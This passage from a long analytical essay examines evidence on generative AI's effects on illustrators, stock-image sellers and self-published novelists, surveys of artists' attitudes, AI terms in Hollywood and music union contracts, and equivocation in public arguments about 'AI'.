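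Some illustrators may have stopped posting in protest, out of gloom, or to keep their pictures out of training data. But the fall was larger among those who drew characters from franchises where AI images had become common, which suggests that competition mattered too. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks each, and many Pixiv artists find paying subscribers through that kind of attention. The illustrators most exposed to AI competition began drawing characters from more franchises and avoided tags popular with AI users. The data don't include income, so the 10% fall measures only activity.

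#### Self-published novels

The most recent evidence is about books. Chakrabarty and colleagues matched 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. They ran detection software on the full text of each book. In one in five books, the software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated. These books sold worse than average at launch, but their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

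The number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on sales, because revenue per book would probably have fallen even if nobody had used AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and then fills up with ageing titles, which usually sell less than new ones.

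A fairer comparison counts only each book's earnings from pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. On this measure, novels with no detected AI text released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror, they earned 35% more. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there. This pattern fits the idea that AI books are crowding out human ones, but genres differ in many ways, a single exception is weak evidence, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the results as associations.

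#### Who gains

These studies find losses among people who don't use AI and growth that goes mostly to newcomers. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv took up AI. On the stock-image platform, buyers had more pictures to choose from, and new sellers got most of the extra business. In the book sample, eight titles with substantial AI text brought in $1.7 million under one author name, before Amazon's cut. The optimists are right that markets can grow, but established artists can still lose, as the protesters say.

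The measured losses are also far below what PJ Accetturo predicted when he said AI will "wipe out everyone". But most of the picture data come from 2022 to early 2024, and generators have improved a lot since then. The data also cover particular websites, so they are little help in judging the effect on salaried work in studios and design firms. Employment figures for a whole industry are hard to interpret because so much else changes at the same time, such as the mergers and cuts in Hollywood.

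### What artists report

Surveys and interviews can include people who don't appear in sales data, such as salaried concept artists. But they rely on artists' own judgments about what caused their troubles, and an illustrator who knows her income fell may not know why a client stopped calling.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional visual artists, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Three quarters made their living mainly through art. Of all respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 92% strongly disliked it. In their own work, 85% never used generative AI of any kind, and 88% never used image generators. Yet 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day.

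Most of them also said that it had damaged their careers:

| Reported effect of generative AI | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities for income | 90% |
| Having to compete with generative AI | 80% |
| Worse career growth | 77% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| A less sustainable career | 74% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Worse prospects for their career | 61% |
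| Less power to negotiate | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

Lower income is the most concrete of these complaints and one of the least common. Forty-three percent of respondents reported no effect on their income. Some artists may be losing opportunities without yet losing money, or they may notice a gloomier mood more readily than a change in their income. A few were doing well. One illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things.

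Roughly a third of the artists said that bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Encouragement came more often from formal employers. One artist's former boss had told staff that anyone who wanted a future at the company needed to "embrace" AI. Freelancers more often had clients who didn't want it, because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. A scientific illustrator said that art directors would "blacklist immediately" anyone caught using it. This is one person's account, but it is more direct than most evidence on blacklisting.

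#### What the 99% shows

The researchers tried to limit the survey to professional artists. The 343 people recruited online had to supply evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, and the other 35 came through a professional convention or artists whom the researchers trusted. But the respondents may not be typical of professional artists. The first author, who is also an illustrator, asked artists in his social network to share the invitation on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Discord. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which would attract people with a grievance, and nobody was paid to take the survey.

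Selection bias could have inflated the survey's 99% figure. If 80% of all professional artists disliked generative AI, they would have to be about 25 times as likely as the others to end up in the survey to produce that result. If only half disliked it, they would have to be 99 times as likely. Such ratios would be absurd in an ordinary postal survey, but a ratio of 25 is not so hard to believe in online art communities where people share lists of AI users to block.

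So the survey is good evidence that intense dislike is common among professional artists in these networks, most of whom live in North America and Europe. It doesn't show whether the figure for all artists is 95% or 70%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and don't claim to represent the whole profession. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) misreports the survey, saying that 85% of the artists "completely refused to use it at all", when the figure was for never using it at work.

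#### Painters in China

A much smaller study gives nearly the opposite impression. Meng and colleagues recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021, 11 of them professionals, and questioned them every year until 2025. The painters rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they felt positive about using generative AI in creative work. The average was 2.2 in 2021 and fell to 1.2 in 2022, when AI pictures began to flood art sites. It then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, before slipping to 7.6 in 2025. The professionals ended up more positive than the hobbyists.

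The painters' enthusiasm was partly a response to pressure. One said in 2024 that he had no choice but to use AI, because his colleagues already did and it could finish in a minute what took him ten days. In 2025, five of the 14 painters still taking part reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One had gone from making a concept drawing a week to three or four a day with AI, for about the same money, while her clients asked for more revisions. Over the five years, the painters' average agreement that copyright and authorship needed sorting out rose from 7.8 to 9.6.

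With so few painters, the averages are weak evidence about Chinese artists in general. The earlier of the two papers on the study also lists one painter as having dropped out after 2022 but quotes him in 2025, and several remarks are worded noticeably differently in the two papers. I trust any particular number or quotation less than the broad shift from hostility toward AI to using it.

Freelancers in Bangladesh describe a similar bind. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 of them, including 11 in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. A graphic designer said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. These are also impressions, but they are a reason not to treat using AI as a sign of approval.

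#### Text models and image models

Some visual artists object to image generators but are relaxed about chatbots. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ORIBA*, asked 14 artists who create original characters to rate their attitudes from 1 to 5. Text systems such as ChatGPT averaged 4.07, and image systems such as Midjourney averaged 3.07. Ratings of image systems ranged from 1 to 5, while ratings of text systems varied much less. The artists had volunteered to try a chatbot that plays their characters, so they were probably friendlier to text models than most artists. But a few artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey also avoided image generators while using ChatGPT for things like marketing keywords.

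One of the 14 complained that image generators use unauthorised pictures and reproduce their creators' styles. But developers also trained text models on books and articles without permission, so consent alone can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that people mind most when a machine does the part of the work they regard as their own. A novelist might happily generate a rough picture of her hero but be appalled by a generated chapter. Not everyone is so selective. One artist Taylor and colleagues interviewed, who paints and writes fan fiction, felt guilty about once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept.

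### Whether generated work is worth having

Keith Haring deliberately left one of his last paintings, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to represent the way AIDS interrupts lives, including his own. In late 2023, someone posted a version completed with generative AI, and many people were furious. Even if the new part imitated Haring's style competently, it ruined the picture by filling the space he had left empty to represent that interruption.

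Many artists think a work's value generally depends on who made it and how, though less starkly than in Haring's case. One artist in Taylor and colleagues' study imagined seeing a realistic image online. He would think it was cool if the caption said it was a photograph, but he would be amazed if it said someone had painted it in acrylic. Other participants talked about art having a "soul", or about pottery and crochet as gifts that show affection. On this view, a generated picture can be beautiful and still lack what they want from art.

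There are two good replies. First, people often want pictures for purposes where the maker hardly matters, such as a photo of a woman filling up her car for an article on petrol prices. On the stock-image platform, buyers could see which images were AI-generated and bought them in large numbers. Second, the person using the tool may contribute so much that it would be odd to say the picture has no human maker. One of the Chinese painters, a hobbyist, sketches by hand, uses AI to fill in the base colours, then corrects the mistakes and paints the details himself. Another uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face.

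Some critics of generative AI value pictures that no human would have made. Several of the queer artists liked the early generators, whose images were strange and full of mistakes. A fan artist called these "way more art" than the polished images that came later, because "you could see a machine struggling to comprehend stuff". The artists objected to machines imitating human artists, not to machine-made images as such.

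I don't think evidence can settle whether a work needs a human maker to be valuable. People can care only about how a picture looks, or care about who painted it, without making a factual mistake. But their disagreement doesn't justify either side deceiving the other, and much generated work reaches people without a label. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether they contained AI text. Many readers bought them without being told, so their sales don't show that readers are happy to read AI novels. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it.

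#### Flooding

People can object to the volume of generated work even if they see nothing wrong with a single generated picture. If generated work is cheap and plentiful enough, audiences may struggle to find human work they would have preferred. The loss of bookmarks on Pixiv is some evidence of this. In the novel sample, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months where AI books were rarest, and about 63% where they were most common. One science fiction writer told Taylor and colleagues that magazines she submits to had temporarily stopped taking submissions because of AI-generated spam.

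It is harder to say whether the flood makes art more uniform. Six of the 14 Chinese painters interviewed in 2025 found AI's polish monotonous. Goldberg and Lam, however, report that variety on the stock-image platform rose by 28% to 35%. Their main measure is how far new images differ from the average image before AI arrived, so ten thousand pictures in the same glossy new style would score well despite looking much alike. Kim and colleagues mention a study by Zhou and Lee that found a decline in collective novelty.

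Labels would help with deception and flooding, since people who want human work could filter out the rest. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, credible ways to prove where a work came from become economically important. A label could also raise the price of human work, as "handmade" does for pottery. But labels would not help an illustrator whose magazine knowingly uses generated pictures because they are cheaper.

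## What have unions won in their contracts?

An illustrator can do little if a magazine uses generated pictures instead of hers. Hollywood's writers and actors are better placed, because their unions negotiate minimum terms with all the big studios at once and can strike if the talks fail. Both unions struck in 2023, partly over AI, and video game performers followed in 2024. The resulting contracts have detailed rules on how an employer may use AI on a particular film or game, but very little on training AI models.

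### The writers' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about advances in technology, according to the WGA's comparison of offers (2023). The writers then struck for 148 days.

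They won much of what they wanted on the first two points, though indirectly. Under the contract's AI article, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and similar work. A studio therefore can't credit a chatbot as a writer or use one to reduce a human writer's fee, but the article does not forbid the studio to generate a script with AI.

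The fee matters because rewriting a screenplay pays less than writing a new one. Without a special rule, a studio could generate a poor draft in a few minutes and hire someone to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. Under the WGA (2023) contract text, the writer in this case must get at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional payment for starting without assigned material, as if the studio had given her nothing to work from. The generated draft also can't reduce her credit or take away her "separated rights", which include payments for sequels.

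The studio must tell a writer if any material it gives her was generated. It can't make her write with ChatGPT, but she may do so if the studio agrees, and the result then counts as her own work. The studio can refuse, for example because it fears that generated passages would weaken its copyright.

These rules on pay and credit cover only generated material that nobody has yet published or exploited. A studio might try to avoid them by publishing a generated story as an e-book and then hiring a writer to adapt it. The contract forbids publishing material to evade the rules, but the guild could find that purpose hard to prove.

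The third demand failed. Both sides agreed that the law on training was uncertain and reserved their rights. Writers can still argue in court, as they could before the strike, that training on their scripts violates rights they have kept.

### Why the contract separates two kinds of AI

The writers' contract describes generative AI as "a subset of artificial intelligence that learns patterns from data and produces content", and gives ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. It excludes "traditional AI", such as the software used in computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and programs that perform "operational and analytical functions". Under the contract, neither kind counts as a writer, but the rules on disclosure, fees and consent apply only to generative AI.

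Campaigners against "AI" don't have to decide whether the word covers a program that paints out a stunt performer's safety wire. A contract needs a clearer definition, because an arbitrator has to decide what it means if a studio and the guild disagree. If the disclosure rule covered all AI, a studio might have to tell writers about every audience forecast that software helped produce, but a rule that covered only ChatGPT would let the studio avoid disclosure by switching to another chatbot.

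The line between generative AI and other AI is still blurred. Visual effects companies now also use generative models, which learn patterns from data and produce content. That rarely matters to writers, since their rules are about written material. The contract also lets a studio require writers to use "a GAI [generative AI] program that detects potential copyright infringement or plagiarism". By the contract's own definition, a program that only detects plagiarism is not generative. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to asking a chatbot to compare two scripts, which uses a generative model for a predictive task. In practice, the important distinction is whether the software writes something that a writer would otherwise have written.

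### The actors' contract of 2023

SAG-AFTRA's members struck for 118 days in 2023, and their main gains on AI concerned digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio that wants to scan an actor must give her 48 hours' notice and get her consent. She has to sign or initial the consent separately, so the studio can't bury it in a long contract.

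To use the replica in the same film, the studio needs her consent to a "reasonably specific description" of what it will do, unless the material stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. It must also estimate in good faith how many days she would have needed to play the scenes herself, and pay her daily rate for them. At $2,000 a day, three days would earn her $6,000. She may also get residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again. Some performers get nothing extra, including those on large flat fees and those whose existing pay would have covered the additional work.

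To use the replica in a different film, the studio normally has to get the actor's consent again and bargain over pay at that time. She therefore can't sign away every future use of her face when she is hired. The one exception is for other specific projects she is also working on, which the studio can describe when it hires her so that she can consent to them then. Her consent continues after her death unless she limits it.

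The writers' contract bases its rules on the kind of software used, while the actors' contract mostly bases them on what is done to a performance. A studio can remove noise, adjust timing or pitch, and retouch an actor's make-up without asking her, even if it uses machine learning. It usually needs her consent to make her say something new, even if it uses an old program. The rules in the actors' contract should stay relevant longer than a list of technologies would.

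The 2023 contract was much weaker on synthetic performers, generated characters who look human but don't resemble anyone in particular. A studio that wanted to use one in place of an actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". The studio needed a performer's consent only if someone put that performer's name and a facial feature into a prompt and the result recognisably had that feature.

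### Video games

Game performers won similar terms in July 2025 after striking for nearly a year. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, called AI "the centerpiece of our proposal package", TRT World reported. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports that the union's negotiators said generative AI was as "seamless and tempting" in games as in any modern medium, and that employers had fought hard against restrictions. Generative AI is tempting because a game can need thousands of short lines, many for minor characters.

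SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement requires a company to get an actor's specific written consent before creating or using a replica of her, with limited exceptions. It sets minimum pay for replicas and for "real-time generation", in which the software produces new speech while someone is playing, according to Mondaq's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*. Ordinary sound editing remains exempt. Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025) reported that members approved the deal by 95.04% to 4.96% and can suspend consent for new generated material during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing a striking actor's lines from her replica.

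According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, consent and payment generally depend on whether the output is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. That protects an actor whose voice players know, but it may be little help to someone who performs a monster's growls.

### What changed in 2026

The successor agreements for film and television run for four years, so the next full renegotiation is due in 2030. That is a long time to leave AI rules in place, given how much the technology changed between 2023 and 2026. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the writers accepted the extra year to get the employer contributions they needed for their health fund.

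In its summary of the new contract, the WGA describes the health fund as a key focus of the talks and projects $280 million in new employer contributions. The WGA says the contract keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds a rule about selling scripts as training data. Unlike the guild's 2023 comparison of offers, the summary doesn't list AI demands that the studios turned down.

SAG-AFTRA's contract terms changed more. The table below compares some of the 2023 terms with those in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

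| Situation | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A studio builds a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Unclear which replica rules applied | Same rules as for a scanned replica |
| A studio uses a replica that it didn't create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the daily minimum, and residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| A studio uses a replica to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
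| Actors go on strike | No specific rule on replicas | No use of a replica where it needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| A studio sells footage to an outside AI company for training | Regular meetings about training and possible payment | Written notice to the union and, on request, a meeting about the licence |

The 2026 agreement also requires studios to keep replicas secure and stay responsible for them after a sale, unless the union approves the buyer. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

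SAG-AFTRA did not get the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI character Tilly Norwood. People expected the union to propose that a studio using a synthetic performer pay a human actor's wage into a fund, so that it would save no money on the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that this was a non-starter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Advertisers had accepted something similar a year earlier, in the 2025 commercials contract. That contract requires a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human in a main on-camera role to pay one and a half session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

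The studios instead said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. If the union thinks a studio has broken these terms, it can go to arbitration and seek more money than a human actor would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", people involved told TheWrap. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter studios from using synthetic performers. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. A studio must also show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a replica of a real actor. If the studio says a stunt is too dangerous for a human, the union can reply that a replica can do it, provided the actor consents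 and is paid.

That last comparison is a real obstacle, because digital replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things. But uncertainty may not deter studios for long. Once an arbitrator has ruled on a few cases, studios will know roughly what is allowed, and the rulings might favour them. A fixed payment would have been easier to predict and enforce.

### A generated draft and a scanned extra

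Suppose that in late 2026 a studio covered by both agreements uses generative AI to draft a courtroom drama. It then hires a writer to improve the script and an extra to sit in the public gallery for a day.

A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must tell her that AI generated it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, explains that she must be treated as the screenplay's first writer and can't be paid only a rewrite fee. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise her version, he can be paid the rewrite fee, and her script counts when the credits are decided.

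A studio could also try to film the generated draft without hiring a writer. The contract's AI article does not directly ban this, but the studio would risk a dispute with the guild and might have trouble claiming copyright in the script.

An extra must get 48 hours' notice of a scan and give separate written consent, which can go on the employment paperwork. The scan counts as working time if the extra is already working that day, and an extra who comes in only for the scan generally gets a day's pay.

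What the studio owes him next depends on what it does with the replica:

- To put him in the gallery for another scene of the same film, it generally needs his consent to a reasonably specific description. The union's summary lists no extra fee for this if he stays in the background.
- To turn the replica into a main character, it must pay for the days he would have worked in that role, at the higher rate for principal performers.
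- To seat him in the gallery of a sequel, it needs new consent at that time and must pay at least the daily minimum for an extra.

The agreement also bars studios from using replicas to fill the places it reserves for human extras or to avoid hiring the person they scanned. But it reserves only a certain number of places, so a large crowd scene can still contain replicas. The rules don't cover "tiling", an older technique in which a studio fills a stadium by repeating footage of a small crowd.

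To generate a spectator who resembles no real person, a studio has to notify the union, bargain and show significant additional value. Scanning a real extra would usually be simpler, so the contract encourages studios to use replicas, which at least require a real person's consent.

Consent may offer little protection to an extra who needs the work. The union's 2023 summary mentions no rule against studios preferring extras who agree to a scan. Since 2026, a studio has needed an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but it doesn't automatically have to tell the extra the reason.

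### When the employer sells the training data

Studios and record labels own large collections of scripts, films and recordings that AI companies would like to train on. A licence may therefore pay the studio or label rather than the person who wrote the script or played the violin, although campaigners have often treated licensing as the answer to unauthorised training.

The writers' new clause addresses this situation only weakly. A company must notify the guild if an unaffiliated company pays it for a licence to train a public, commercially available generative system on writers' work. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", according to the WGA agreement (2026). The clause does not give writers a veto or a share of the money, and it does not require notice if a studio trains its own private model on scripts it already owns. The actors'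 clause has much the same limits.

Still, notice is useful, because the guild can't demand a share of a deal it doesn't know about. But the guild may have to keep what it learns confidential, so individual writers might not find out how much their scripts were worth.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada, including many who play on other people's records. In October 2026 it launched a campaign and petition, aimed mainly at the record labels, demanding consent, credit and compensation when AI companies use musicians' work. The AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* (2026) says the union is "not here to fight technology or tools for music creation".

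The AFM has sued Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. The union says the labels licensed their catalogues to Suno and Udio, which make AI music generators, without paying the musicians who played on the recordings. The claim is based on "new use" fees, which musicians' contracts require when a label reuses a recording in certain ways, such as placing an album track in a film.

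The labels reply that these contracts weren't written with generative AI in mind. The union says the same protections have applied to every change of technology from vinyl to streaming (Houghton, 2026, *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*). Both arguments are plausible. A contract can cover an invention its drafters didn't foresee, but training a model is quite unlike putting a song in a film, since the finished model doesn't normally play the recording to anyone. Which argument prevails will depend on how broadly the contract describes a new use.

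The labels have a weaker case if they argue that musicians contributed nothing of value to the licences, because they had sued AI music companies for training on recordings without permission. Houghton points out that it is awkward to demand payment for training data while denying a share to the musicians who performed on the recordings. But this argument is about fairness and doesn't prove that the existing contract gives musicians a share.

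*Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, makes a different argument for consent. A label may own the copyright in a recording but not the performer's rights in her voice and identity, so it may not be able to license those rights to an AI company. This argument is strongest for a singer whose voice people recognise. A violinist in a string section probably has to rely more on the contract claim, since few listeners could recognise her playing.

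Payment would be easier to arrange than meaningful credit. A label could pay a fee for each recording it licenses without knowing how much that recording influenced any particular song. If credit means listing everyone whose playing went into the training data, the list could have many thousands of names, and a violinist might gain little from being on it.

The AFM was due to resume talks on 3 November 2026 with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on a new Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which covers major-label recordings in the United States and Canada. The union wanted the new agreement to include binding rules on AI, whatever happened in the lawsuit over the old one.

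### Who and what the contracts leave out

These agreements apply only to employers that have signed them and to the work they cover. The WGA's rules on generated drafts don't protect novelists or people who write scripts for companies outside the agreement. Freelance illustrators usually have to negotiate alone. In the United States, self-employed people who jointly set their fees can break competition law, because it may treat them as businesses fixing prices.

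Even workers under a union contract may find violations hard to detect. A writer who receives an outline can't easily tell whether a studio executive wrote it or generated it with AI, and detection software makes mistakes. The disclosure rule depends heavily on companies being honest and on people inside them being willing to report violations.

The contracts also do little about models that developers have already trained. OpenAI did not sign the writers' agreement, so the WGA can't take it to arbitration for training on scripts. And because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, writers often need the studios to enforce it. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI companies.

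On 29 October 2026 the writers', actors', musicians' and directors' unions also filed a joint brief supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. They said AI companies had trained on their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent. The musicians' union was backing a copyright owner in that case, but in its own lawsuit it accused copyright owners of withholding the proceeds of AI licences from musicians.

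## How do arguments slip from generative AI to AI in general?

Arguments on social media and in newspapers have no contract to define "AI" and no arbitrator, so people can change what they mean by the word halfway through without noticing. For example:

1. AI finds tumours that doctors miss.
2. Midjourney is AI.
3. So anyone who campaigns against Midjourney is campaigning against something that finds tumours.

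Both premises are true if "AI" means scan-reading software in the first and the whole category in the second. But the conclusion follows only if the scan reader and the image generator are the same thing. This mistake, called equivocation, is easy to spot when the two senses are far apart, as with river banks and banks that lend money, but the senses of "AI" are close enough that the switch can go unnoticed. A simple test is to replace "AI" with the name of the particular system each time. The premises become "scan-reading software finds tumours" and "Midjourney is an image generator", and nothing follows from them about people who campaign against Midjourney.

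### What is unclear about the word

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix distinguish three ways the word "AI" is indeterminate.

The first reason is that "AI" doesn't consistently refer to one kind of thing. Someone who says that AI uses too much water might mean a chatbot, the model behind it, a data centre or the whole industry.

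The second is conceptual, because people don't agree on what something must do to count as AI. Dahlgren jokes that people will call even logistic regression in Excel "AI". Logistic regression is a standard statistical method older than any chatbot.

The third is ontological. The things people call AI may not be one kind of thing with a shared nature. Luccioni and LaCroix think history, institutions and marketing do much to hold the category together.

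A word can be indeterminate in one of these ways without the others. Gardeners know that a weed is a plant growing where they don't want it, for instance, but weeds have no biology in common.

Calling a plant a weed also judges it. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly call "AI" a thick normative concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Their examples are mostly flattering, since calling a product AI suggests that it is sophisticated, intelligent or authoritative. Among artists, the word is often an insult. The r/Art moderator who told Ben Moran that his picture looked like AI meant it as a criticism. Either judgment can spread to things that don't deserve it. A chatbot may benefit from people's admiration for a cancer detector, and a program that removes hiss from recordings may get some of the blame for image generators.

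In Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary world, "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport, which causes problems beyond the confusion over bikes and trucks. In the passage Dahlgren quotes, engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and people call their car dealers about the new models. Fraudsters do well because buyers can't tell which claims to believe. Similarly, software that predicts protein structures is a great achievement, but it is no reason to expect better answers from an airline's chatbot.

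The comparison breaks down for general-purpose models, because a bike can't double as a truck.

### Jensen Huang's climate argument

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use to train and run large models. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time. But he also said, "if you want a future that's sustainable, lean into AI", as Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports. Luccioni and LaCroix object that he runs two kinds of AI together. Written out, the argument they criticise goes roughly like this:

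1. AI helps to fight climate change. (Here "AI" means mostly small predictive models, used in climate modelling, materials science and wildlife monitoring.)
2. AI needs many more data centres. (Here it means large generative models.)
3. So building many more data centres helps to fight climate change.

They say that the useful programs are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading companies' models, and that large language models have shown little value in climate work so far.

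For *The AI climate hoax* (2026), climate analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from companies such as Google and Microsoft and bodies such as the International Energy Agency. Most of the benefits came from older, smaller kinds of machine learning. He found no case of a consumer chatbot leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions, according to *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* by Thorne, who works for one of the environmental groups that commissioned the study.

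The groups' headline figure, that 74% of the claims are "unproven", is weaker than it sounds. Thorne says that 26% of the claims cited published academic papers, and the 74% appears to be the rest. If so, a claim based on a company's careful measurements would count as unproven. Joshi admitted in an interview with Jungblut (2026), in *AI That Helps the Climate Is Very Different*, that he had found no reliable figures for the energy use of older kinds of AI. He assumed it was "not massive", which is reasonable for a program that spots forest fires.

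A model's electricity use depends more on its size and how often people run it than on whether it is generative, so AI doesn't divide neatly into harmless predictive models and wasteful generative ones. Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast, for example, is generative because it uses diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, but it is far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots.

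#### Did Huang equivocate?

Huang has certainly blurred the two kinds of AI at times. NVIDIA's *Climate Week Forecast* quotes him crediting the "generative AI revolution" with a new era of sustainability, on a page that also promotes faster weather and climate prediction. But his argument to Klein seems to have been different. In the summary by 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, Huang says that AI will increase the use of fossil fuels in the short term but speed up investment in sustainable energy in the long term. He had argued along similar lines in February, when he said that market forces were "forcing us to invest in energy supply", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026). This argument can be set out as follows:

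1. Data centres for AI need a huge amount of electricity.
2. That demand will pay for new energy supply, much of it clean.
3. So building data centres will speed up the move to clean energy.

"AI" has the same sense throughout, and the argument is equally strong or weak whether the computers model the climate or generate cartoons. The second premise is doubtful. In February Huang predicted cheaper energy, which is not necessarily cleaner. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that many new data centres run on their own gas generators because renewable power and grid connections can take years to arrive. This is a disagreement about energy, so clarifying the word "AI" won't resolve it.

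Jacobin, a socialist magazine, mentions two other technology leaders who hope that AI will make discoveries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might deliver a "perfect battery", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for better ways to remove carbon from the air. If they mean that the successors of today's large models will do this research, they aren't equivocating either, because the models that need the data centres would also make the discoveries. Jacobin accepts that such breakthroughs could come well before mid-century, but doubts that politics would change quickly enough for them to prevent catastrophe.

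There are at least three climate arguments for AI, and they need different evidence. A small model that improves wind forecasts is good evidence for building more small models, but it doesn't show that data centres will attract investment in clean power or that a future chatbot will invent a new battery.

Huang's argument about jobs has a similar weakness. He told Klein that software had become good at reading scans without replacing radiologists, because reading scans is only a task, while a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease. He accepted that some jobs, such as certain kinds of telephone customer service, consist almost entirely of one task. Illustrators mostly sell finished pictures, so the example of radiologists offers them little reassurance.

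### From scraped art to every kind of AI

Opponents of generative AI can make the same mistake in the other direction:

1. Companies trained AI on artists' work without permission. (Here "AI" means particular image generators.)
2. People shouldn't use products made in that way.
3. So people shouldn't use AI. (Here it means everything with that name.)

The conclusion about AI in general covers software that reads hospital scans, though its developers probably didn't need paintings to build it. Whether patients agreed to the use of their scans may be a separate question, and we can't answer it by looking at how artists were treated.

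People more often make this slip by dropping the word "generative" than by writing out the argument. For example, Jiang and colleagues' survey was about generative AI, but even Luccioni and LaCroix, who warn against using "AI" loosely, report that 99% of the artists "disliked AI". A careful reader will understand what they mean because they mention generative AI earlier in the sentence, but someone who repeats only the number may not.

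Protesters have even less room for definitions. Luccioni and LaCroix describe posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. People who object to different things can march together without specifying on their posters which ones they mean, but someone drafting a rule or a law has to be specific.

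"AI" is not the only word that causes this trouble. The reply that models learn just as people do can depend on two senses of "learn":

1. Anyone may learn from a published book without asking the author.
2. A language model learns from published books.
3. So its developer doesn't have to ask the authors.

In the first premise, "learning" means a person studying a book, while in the second it means a program adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty. Rehak (2021) explains in *The Language Labyrinth* that such words do no harm among specialists, who treat them as technical terms, but lose that restricted meaning in journalism and politics. He points out that a neural network never gets bored with its training data and decides to learn something else. A defender of the argument can still claim that the two processes are alike in whatever way matters for permission, but has to support that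 claim with more than the shared word.

### Chatbots and superintelligence

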